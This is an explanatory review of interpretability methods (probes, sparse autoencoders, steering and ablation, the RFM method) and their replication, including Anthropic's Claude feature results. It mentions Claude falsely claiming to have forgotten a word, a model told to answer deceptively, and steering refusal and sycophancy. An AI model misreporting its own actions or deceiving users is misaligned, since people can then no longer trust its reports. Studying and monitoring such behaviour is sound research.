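# Internal directions in large language models: finding them, replicating them, and using them to explain predictions

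## How directions inside a language model are found and tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one fragment at a time. To predict each fragment, it computes long lists of numbers. Many concepts that people can name, such as the sentiment of a film review or whether the model is about to refuse a request, correspond to particular patterns in those lists. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because they can treat each list as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions and the pattern as an arrow in that space. Work on directions belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks compute internally. Much of the interest is practical. If a model's invention of a fact, or its reliance on a patient's race, corresponds to a direction, people could use that direction to detect the behavior and perhaps remove it.

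Papers on the subject make three different claims and often fail to distinguish them. The first is that a concept is readable, meaning that an observer can recover it from the model's internal numbers. The second is that the model uses the concept, so its output would change if the concept were absent. The third is that acting on the direction corrects the model's errors, which is what a hospital or a software company would want. Evidence of readability is easy to obtain and common, but it does not establish the other two claims.

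### From text to activations

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector computed at one layer for one token is called an activation, written $h$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

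Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds its result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

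where $h_0$ is the vector from the initial lookup. This running total is the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum for all later layers unless something cancels it, and that makes the residual stream a convenient place to measure and to intervene. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

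### Concepts as directions

The idea that meanings are directions is older than today's models. In early word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to activations. Its weak form is that some concepts are directions, and its strong form is that all or nearly all are. If a concept has a direction $d$ of length one, the projection of an activation $h$ onto $d$ measures how strongly the concept is present. This projection is the dot product $h \cdot d$, the sum of the products of matching entries.

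The strong form is almost certainly false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral when they add. No failure can refute the weak form, because it only makes a claim about "some" concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that every claim specify its model, layer, concept and dataset. An experiment with a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Simple classifiers reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy when used to identify black and white pieces from the model's activations, but 99 percent when used to identify "my" and "your" pieces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis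 but a family", whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.

Linear directions can describe features even in a deep, nonlinear network, and Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to the architecture. Parts of a model exchange information through matrices, and the paper proves that any feature a matrix can recover must lie in the same subspace in every context. The researchers also trained a small model on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual matrix. The model solved about 95 percent of problems, while a linear classifier on the same activations solved about 20 percent. The theorem assumes that a linear map recovers the feature, so it does not rule out features represented as circles or spirals.

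To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Intuitions from two dimensions mislead here. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size, one over the square root of 4,096, so a cosine of 0.3 between two separately derived directions can be far above chance.

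A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for many more than 4,096 directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. One neuron, a single entry of an activation, may then respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead of examining neurons one by one. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, because neurons can also mix concepts when a model has enough dimensions to keep them separate.

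### Difference of means

The simplest recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. Average the activations in each set and subtract:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Imagine a model with only two numbers per token, and six sentences with these activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Projection onto the unit direction |
|---|---|---|
| French 1 | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
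| French 2 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| French 3 | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| English 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| English 2 | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| English 3 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The French activations average (5, 6) and the English ones average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The last column gives each activation's dot product with this direction. For example, the value for French 1 is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2.

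Every French sentence scores above every English one. Researchers usually summarize such a ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here all nine French–English pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If we add a fourth English sentence at (4.5, 5.5), it scores 7.1 and outranks French 2, so eleven of the twelve pairs are in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC ignores how common the positive cases are, so a detector of something rare can have a high AUROC even when most of the cases it flags are false positives.

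The two sets of texts should differ in the concept and little else. Braun's thesis used contrastive activation addition, which pairs each text with a near-copy. For example, one question offers ten dollars now or a hundred in a week, and its two versions differ only in the letter of the answer. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes what they share, and averaging over 250 pairs reduces the effect of any single question's peculiarities.

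### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. For a yes-or-no property it has the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to reduce errors on labelled examples, and $w$ then serves as the direction. It need not match the difference of means. That recipe looks only at where the centres of the two groups lie, while a probe also exploits how the activations scatter around them.

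Some researchers use small neural networks as probes. These score higher than linear probes, but their scores are weaker evidence that the model represents the property, because a flexible enough probe may compute it from loosely related signals. A linear probe is less able to do this.

### Sparse autoencoders

Difference of means and probes both find a concept that somebody chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

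$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction, and the matching row of the encoder decides when it is active; together they make one SAE feature. The dictionary has several times more entries than the activation has numbers. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

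whose first term penalises poor reconstruction and whose second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy rougher.

Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), $\lambda$ is 1, and the activation is (3, 4). With only the third direction, the best strength is 4.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a total of 4.75. The best mixture of the other two has strengths 2.5 and 3.5 and a total of 6.5, so training favours the single feature that fits. The penalty also systematically shrinks feature strengths, here to 4.5 when 5 would be exact. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ most active features, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

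The features have no labels, so people or another language model look at the texts that activate each feature most and guess what it stands for. These guesses can be wrong. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with "s" that did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word had absorbed part of the first feature's direction. Many features may never activate, and a second training run can produce a substantially different dictionary of features.

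### Steering and ablation

Measuring a projection leaves the model's computation as it was. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers alter the activation partway through and let the remaining layers run. Steering adds the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. In the toy example, $\alpha = 5$ moves English 2 from (2, 3) to (5, 7), which raises its projection from 3.6 to 8.6, well inside the French range. With a real model, the experimenter would then check whether the model continues the text in French.

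Ablation removes the direction. For a $d$ of length one,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

French 1 becomes (4, 6) − 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (−0.32, 0.24). English 1 becomes the same point, since the two sentences differed only along $d$. But ablation sets the projection to zero, while the English sentences had an average projection of 2.8. Removing a concept this way can push an activation to where ordinary text would never put it, which may cause some of the damage that follows.

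If ablating a direction changes the output, the model was probably using something along that direction. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still use the information even if the output doesn't change, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere. Successful steering shows that pushing along the direction can influence the output, though perhaps through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

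Steering is also more reliable for some behaviours than others, and it has side effects. Across 36 behaviours, Braun found it more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed the same way, because an average represents scattered differences poorly. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while limiting the loss of accuracy on three general tests. When the limit was one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings kept both the behavioural effect and the general abilities on fresh data. When it was three points, 72.7 percent did.

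### Readable information that the model does not use

A probe can succeed by reading information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. It can also pick up a correlate of the target property, such as word frequency instead of grammatical category. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared what probes can read with what affects the model's answers in Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots released from throughout training. Across six model sizes and eight snapshots, probes read the target property with an AUROC of at least 0.990. In 43 of the 48 combinations, adding the probe's direction to the activation shifted the answers no more than adding random directions did. In four of the other five, it shifted them the wrong way.

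That gap is striking, but many of the snapshots come from early in training, when the models could barely do the task. The largest model's own answer scores started at an AUROC of 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the final snapshot. Another caveat is that the main test used a step of fixed length, which becomes a smaller share of the activation as activations grow, though Xun reports that responses stayed flat over the range of strengths tried.

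Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an SAE to split a truth probe into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Ablating features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers. Ablating an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

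Some of this difference comes from the selection, since the researchers picked the shared features partly for how strongly they affected the answer. When they made the rankings on half of the data and ran the ablations on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent versus 8.5 percent. Features that mattered most to the probe still had modest effects on the model. The model was using the features removed in this experiment, but removing them did not make it more accurate. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "true" to "false", and accuracy did not improve from its initial 40 percent.

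Steering can mislead in a similar way if the experimenter checks only the internal measurement. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes steering along the directions of 53 mathematical concepts. In the smaller of two models, steering moved the concept's own readout as intended for 36 of them, but the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per hundred words with or without steering.

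### What each control rules out

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction changes its output. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), random directions of matched size changed the tone 5 to 10 percent of the time. A random-direction control therefore rules out disturbance alone as the cause of an effect. This control is a weaker check on ablation, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that ablating a concept's direction removed an average of 66.3 percent of the separation between texts with and without the concept. Ablating random directions removed about $1/d$ of it, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, as geometry alone predicts.

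A harder test compares a direction with one for a different concept. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) required a "Paris" direction to raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, a "Tokyo" direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither. They also showed why pushes must be of comparable size. With an unscaled push, larger models in the Qwen3 family appeared easier to steer. When they set the push as a fixed fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, they found no significant trend with model size.

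Shuffling the labels shows how much of a direction's performance comes from the procedure itself. If "French" and "English" are assigned at random to the six sentences above, the difference of means still yields a direction, and a real direction has to outperform it. A probe can also score well by memorising which words carry which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Control tasks expose this by giving each word a random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, so scores of 95 and 90 percent give a selectivity of five points. Shuffling does not catch confounds. If every French sentence were also longer than every English one, the direction would outperform the shuffled control but still partly measure length.

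Testing on held-out data, which were not used to find the direction or choose the settings, guards against results that arise by chance during selection. When Wu and colleagues picked the neurons that best distinguished a concept, the separation was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick them but about 2 on new data. Raj fixed each layer and strength before using the test set, and the gains there correlated closely with the earlier ones (rank correlation 0.945). However, held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the rest and share its quirks.

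### Four meanings of replication

When a paper reports that a direction "replicates", the word can refer to any of four things.

| What changes | What success shows |
|---|---|
| New data | The direction or its effect does not depend on the particular examples |
| New seed | It does not depend on the random choices in a training run, such as an SAE's starting values |
| New model | Other networks have a corresponding direction, or show the same effect |
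| New team | Other people can obtain the result from the published description |

Success in one row is little evidence of success in the others. For example, a difference of means has no random starting point, so recomputing it from the same model and texts always gives the same direction, but that direction may still fail on new texts.

Claims that a result replicates in a new model need the most careful wording. The axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, so the 4,096 numbers that define a direction in one model are meaningless in another without a learned mapping between the two. Raj extracted new directions in each of the four models, which replicates the method and its effect but doesn't show that the models share a direction. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where models arrive at similar algorithms, and strong universality, where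 the representations themselves converge. There is less evidence for strong universality, and that evidence has proved fragile.

A replication can confirm a result and still change how it should be interpreted. Tiwari and colleagues rebuilt an existing truth probe using the original procedure and matched its published performance, then found that few of its leading features affected the model's output. Braun describes a similar history for contrastive activation addition. Panickssery and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and reported good average results on Llama 2. Tan and colleagues tested it the same year on the 7B version of Llama 2 and on another model, and found that it had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs.

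## A general method for extracting concept directions

Difference of means and linear probes look for a concept along one straight line in activation space. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) first trained a more flexible predictor to recognize the concept, then worked out which directions its predictions depended on. Like a probe, and unlike an SAE, the method searches for a concept that somebody has chosen. Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT led the work, and *Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. The evidence for universality is much stronger for some models, languages and tasks than for others.

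### From labelled prompts to directions

The method starts with prompts labelled 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they don't. To distinguish Isaac Newton, the physicist, from Cam Newton, the American football player, the researchers took sentences from the Wikipedia articles on both men. In each prompt, they asked whether a fact was about Isaac Newton and then gave one of the sentences. They ran the prompts through the model and kept the last token's activation at each layer, because it can contain information from all the earlier tokens.

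At each layer they trained a recursive feature machine (RFM), an algorithm that members of the same team had introduced in 2024. It scores a new activation $x$ by comparing it with every training activation $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,z) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right)$$

The similarity $K$ is 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $L$. The matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts toward that distance. In the first round, every direction counts equally. Kernel ridge regression solves for the weights $\alpha_i$ exactly, so this step is fast.

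The algorithm then measures what the predictor relied on. The gradient of $f$ at $x_i$, written $g_i$, points the way the prediction rises fastest there. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the $n$ training activations gives a new matrix:

$$M = \frac{g_1 g_1^\top + g_2 g_2^\top + \dots + g_n g_n^\top}{n}$$

The researchers then put this $M$ into the similarity formula, which gives more weight to directions that mattered to the prediction, and fit the predictor again. After eight rounds in most of the experiments, they took the top eigenvectors of $M$ as the concept directions for that layer. These eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions along which the predictions changed most.

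To combine the layers into one detector, the researchers projected each layer's activation onto that layer's top directions and joined the results into one list. With two directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the list has 64 numbers. The researchers then trained a second predictor, either another RFM or a linear regression, on held-out examples to turn the list into a decision.

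To steer the model, the researchers added each layer's first direction to every token's activation at that layer, using the same strength $\varepsilon$ for all layers. Steering does not require a second predictor. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they chose the sign that made the projections correlate positively with the labels.

### Where a nonlinear predictor should help

Imagine a model with two numbers per activation. The concept is present at (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and absent at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. The curved function $f(x) = x_1^2/4$ gets all four points right. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point, (−1, 0) at the second and zero at the other two. The plain average of these gradients is zero, but multiplying each gradient by itself removes the minus sign:

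$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is (1, 0), the axis that matters. An RFM should therefore help when a concept's presence depends nonlinearly on a direction, or on several directions at once. When a concept lies along one line, a linear probe's gradient points along its weights $w$ everywhere, so an RFM adds little.

The toy example also suggests that detection should gain more than steering. The four projections onto (1, 0) are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and a curved second predictor can separate 2 and −2 from the two zeros. But neither end of that axis has more of the concept than the other, so adding a fixed vector along it would not consistently strengthen or weaken the concept.

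An RFM can also learn from graded labels, such as ratings of 1 to 5, as can ordinary linear regression. Difference of means needs two groups, and so does principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most.

### Detecting hallucinations

Beaglehole and colleagues tested their detectors on existing hallucination benchmarks. HaluEval's question-answering part contains correct and hallucinated answers to questions about given facts, and its general part covers other responses. The task on FAVA was to detect whether a text contained any hallucinations. The table gives accuracy in percent for detectors that use activations from Llama 3.1 8B. LAT is an earlier method that uses PCA, and LLM-Check computes statistics from a model's activations.

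| Detector | HaluEval questions | HaluEval general | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, layers combined by linear regression | 93.7 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Linear regression, layers combined the same way | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 |
| Logistic probes, layers combined by logistic regression | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 |
| RFM, best single layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 |
| Linear regression, best single layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
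| Logistic probe, best single layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 |
| LAT | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| LLM-Check | 51.6 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 60.0 | 76.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.2 | 65.2 | 66.9 |

The largest gap on HaluEval's questions is between reading Llama's activations and asking Llama to judge the answers. This result shows that Llama's activations contain information that separates HaluEval's correct answers from its false ones. It doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that models "know more than they tell", because the detectors had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the judge models had only a prompt. The texts also came from the benchmark, so the experiment reveals little about what happens inside Llama while it is making something up. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might judge better.

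The nonlinear predictor added almost nothing on the questions. It did better on the general part, where the researchers reused directions learned from the questions. There, the single-layer logistic probe dropped from 92.8 to 71.0 percent, and the single-layer RFM only from 91.6 to 82.0. But combining the layers brought plain linear regression to 84.0, within a point of the RFM version, so most of the benefit seems to come from using every layer. The transfer was also only partial, because the researchers trained the combining step on general examples.

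On the general part, LLM-Check reached 67.3 percent accuracy with an F1 score of 0.025. F1 is high only if a detector catches most hallucinations and raises few false alarms, so LLM-Check caught almost none. A detector that never flagged anything would be about as accurate, and GPT-4o's 65.2 percent is no better. GPT-4o's figures for the two HaluEval tasks are identical down to the margin of error, which looks like a copying error. On FAVA, each test set had only 100 texts, and the lead of 68.4 over GPT-4o's 66.9 is well within the reported margins of three to four points.

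A fourth benchmark, HaluEval-Wild, tests classification of user queries that tend to provoke hallucinations into six types, rather than detection of hallucinations themselves. On test sets of 50 queries each, the best single-layer RFM scored 70.2 percent and linear regression scored 68.6 percent.

Outside hallucination detection, the nonlinear predictor (RFM) had its clearest advantage on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. Using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the RFM had an F1 of 0.814, compared with 0.783 for linear regression and 0.564 for the logistic probe. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of toxic messages, the best activation-based detector was linear throughout and scored 0.754, slightly below the 0.772 of a classifier built for that benchmark. ScienceBlog reports that in the *Science* version, the team's probes beat every judge model, including specialised ones, on six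 datasets.

### Steering with harmless concepts

To steer models between programming languages, the researchers collected half-finished translations of programs, some continuing in Python and some in JavaScript, and extracted directions that told them apart. They then added the JavaScript directions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and asked the models to rewrite Python programs. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. The RFM directions did best, followed by the two kinds of regression, while PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 randomly chosen programs that had received top marks. Of these, 14 worked, and the other needed one curly brace removed.

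Steering toward natural languages was easier. All five extraction methods could make the models answer in Spanish, German or Mandarin, with similar ratings, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the RFM. Some content changed along with the language. When asked in English how to treat influenza, the steered Llama answered in Mandarin and recommended antibiotics for "bacterial flu", although influenza is a virus. The steering may have caused this error, or Llama may just be weaker in Mandarin.

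Steering can successfully change what a model talks about while making its answers less accurate. When the researchers asked Llama about Cam Newton's accomplishments while steering it toward Isaac Newton, it described a "Cam Newton (1646-1727)" who wrote the *Principia*. Even the birth year was wrong, since Isaac Newton was born in 1643. When they steered it toward rivers, it said that a bank teller is someone who studies the environment. The researchers count these answers as successes, and they do demonstrate control over the model.

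For ratings, the team trained on Amazon appliance reviews labeled with customers' scores. They then asked both models to review 100 "average" items and varied $\varepsilon$. In both models, this moved the average rating between the lowest and highest scores, and some settings gave intermediate values. This is good evidence that sentiment has a graded direction.

It is strange that any of this works, as the researchers acknowledge, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that distinguishes English from Mandarin should also translate one into the other. For example, two wide, flat clouds of points centred at (0, 0) and (10, 1) may overlap horizontally and be separated only by height. The best detector then points along (0, 1), but moving the first cloud onto the second takes a step of (10, 1). In this example, difference of means would steer better than a classifier, but it did worse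 in the JavaScript experiment.

### The 512 concepts and the choice of token

The *Science* version covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears (marriage, buttons), expertise (a medievalist), moods (boastful), attachment to places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). According to MIT News, the method used 100 prompts clearly related to a concept such as "conspiracy theorist" and 100 that weren't. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the process takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

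A follow-up that Radhakrishnan co-wrote tested how much of the success came from the RFM. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the prompts opened with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". All prompts ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the original study had always taken its activations from the second-to-last. The follow-up instead chose, at each layer, whichever of the four paid most attention to the opening instruction. The scores are percentages:

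| Extraction method | Original token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 |
| Difference of means | 42.1 | 74.4 |
| PCA | 40.9 | 73.8 |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 |

At the original token, the best and worst methods differed by nine points. Changing the token raised the RFM score by 29 points and the difference-of-means score by 32. Fears had looked nearly impossible to steer, with an RFM score of 10.3 percent, but the same method scored 74.5 percent two tokens earlier. The score for moods fell from 99.0 to 72.5 percent. A failure to steer can therefore result from choosing the wrong token. With well-chosen tokens, difference of means comes within four points of the RFM and beats both regressions, as expected from the picture of the two clouds.

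Supervised methods regain an advantage when the labels carry more information. An instruction to fear snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky, yet both prompts are labelled 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced this label with the amount of attention the chosen token paid to the instruction. RFM's score rose to 94.8 percent and linear regression's to 83.5 percent. Difference of means cannot use such labels without modification.

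GPT-4o judged the answers to five questions per concept. The scoring is generous because the researchers kept the best result for each question across several steering strengths, while someone using the method would have to choose a strength in advance. The paper describes the results as percentages of concepts steered, but they are average scores over questions. The comparison also doesn't include steering with a random direction. This omission matters more for a mood such as irritation than for a love of Copenhagen, which random steering is unlikely to produce.

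A more practical doubt is that the training prompts work by telling the model to play a role, so the model can already take on these roles when asked. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before the RFM work, compared many methods on two Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered better than every method that edits activations, and difference of means was among the best at detecting concepts.

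### How general the method is

The method works in several families of open models. The 2025 experiments used two sizes of Llama and Gemma 2 9B, the *Science* version added DeepSeek, and the follow-up added two Qwen models. The researchers extracted new directions each time, so these experiments replicated only the method. Mapping a direction from one model to another is a separate technique. The settings also differ between models. Useful strengths were below 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 to 9 for Gemma and 15 to 21 for the larger Qwen model. Concept information was concentrated in the middle layers of the small Llama, mostly in early layers of the 70-billion-parameter version and in late layers of Qwen.

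The ranking of methods is less stable. On Gemma, combined logistic probes beat the RFM on HaluEval's questions, 92.4 percent to 91.9, and LLM-Check had the best accuracy on FAVA. The attention-based labels lowered the average score on Llama 3.1 70B from 83.0 to 72.5 percent, and the score recovered only after the researchers tripled the training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, the labels improved the score without the extra data. According to UC San Diego, the team found newer and larger models easier to steer but could not test closed models such as Claude.

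Evidence that the method works across languages is limited. In the 2025 experiments, the concept being steered was usually language itself, which doesn't test whether a concept direction extracted in English also works in Hindi. UC San Diego reports that the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi but gives no scores.

Much of the steering evidence also depends on GPT-4o, which rated the translations and scored all 512 concepts. For natural languages, it was instructed not to penalise awkward wording. Running some of the translated programs by hand is a useful check, but these were chosen only from programs with top marks, so the check can't reveal good translations that GPT-4o marked down. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the statements in TruthGen, a benchmark of true and false statements, so a detector trained on it may partly learn how those models write when they are told to be wrong.

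Successful steering does not prove that a direction stands for one concept, either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Beaglehole and colleagues added directions for two concepts, such as poetry and dishonesty, and obtained answers with both qualities, but Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task and, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, and directions extracted from labelled prompts may rarely do so. Still, a concept direction that works at one strength needs testing at others, and so does any sum of two directions.

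## Reproducing Anthropic's published features in an open model

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that SAEs had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and that people could recognise what many of them stood for. Earlier SAE work had used much smaller models. The researchers trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. The researchers then had to work out what a feature stood for and whether the model used it.

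### The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

To show that features were interpretable, Anthropic started with four: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each feature, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 passages that activated it matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, but those that activated it weakly matched less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated slightly on other San Francisco landmarks.

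The researchers chose these four because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer sample, they took 100 random features and 100 random neurons, had Claude 3 Opus write an explanation of each, and tested how well the explanations predicted activity on new text. The explanations of features were more accurate on average. That result supports using SAEs over single neurons, but it doesn't show how many of the millions of features have a correct description.

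It is also harder to check whether a feature activates every time its concept appears. In a small test of this kind, the bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages.

Most of the evidence that features have causal effects came from clamping, a form of steering that holds one feature at a fixed strength on every token. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data. Clamping the bridge feature to ten times that maximum made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With an "addition" feature at five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 when asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the program returns a sum. Strengthening a "code error" feature made Claude give an error message for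 correct code. Clamping the same feature below zero made Claude give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

These effects are so specific that a random disturbance is unlikely to have caused them, although the paper doesn't compare them with random directions. It also reports them as single examples and doesn't count the features that failed to steer the model. Most of the effects needed strengths that never occur in ordinary text, and at around 100 times the maximum, the model typically repeated one token endlessly.

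Ablation gives better evidence about how the model ordinarily uses its features. The researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off the active features one at a time and measured how much the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the steps a person would take. The paper calls this example somewhat cherry-picked and says other prompts gave less clear results.

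In one demonstration that came close to correcting an error, Claude was told to forget a word. It normally claimed, falsely, to have done so. Setting a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum activation made it repeat the word and explain that it could not forget. The demonstration used only one prompt, and the paper states that its results do not show any feature to be useful for safety.

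### The coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B

Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the basic steps on Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with one dictionary of 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

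The researchers' counterpart to Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature was a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". On a paragraph about a café, it activated on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, but not on "ristretto" or "crema". It also activated on German and Japanese translations. The researchers then wrote 16 sentences, four for each level of Anthropic's scale from irrelevant to clean match. The feature's average activation rose with each level.

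Steering with the feature also worked. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but at a strength of 2 it continued with coffee. At −2, the ending of a sentence about a breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil changed from "Arabica coffee" to an unnamed product that was "100% natural". Three more abstract features, for regret, hypothetical statements and lists, also activated and steered the model roughly in line with their labels. With the regret feature at 10, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight".

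Ronge and colleagues, a different team working with a different model, replicated the kind of result Anthropic published but not the particular features. None of the features they describe corresponds to the ones that drew most attention in Claude, such as deception, flattery or errors in code.

### Labels that did not match

Other labels were wrong or badly incomplete:

| Label | What activated the feature |
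|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | The token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Also "morsel" and "morals" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| Discussions of climate change | Nearly 97 percent of all tokens |

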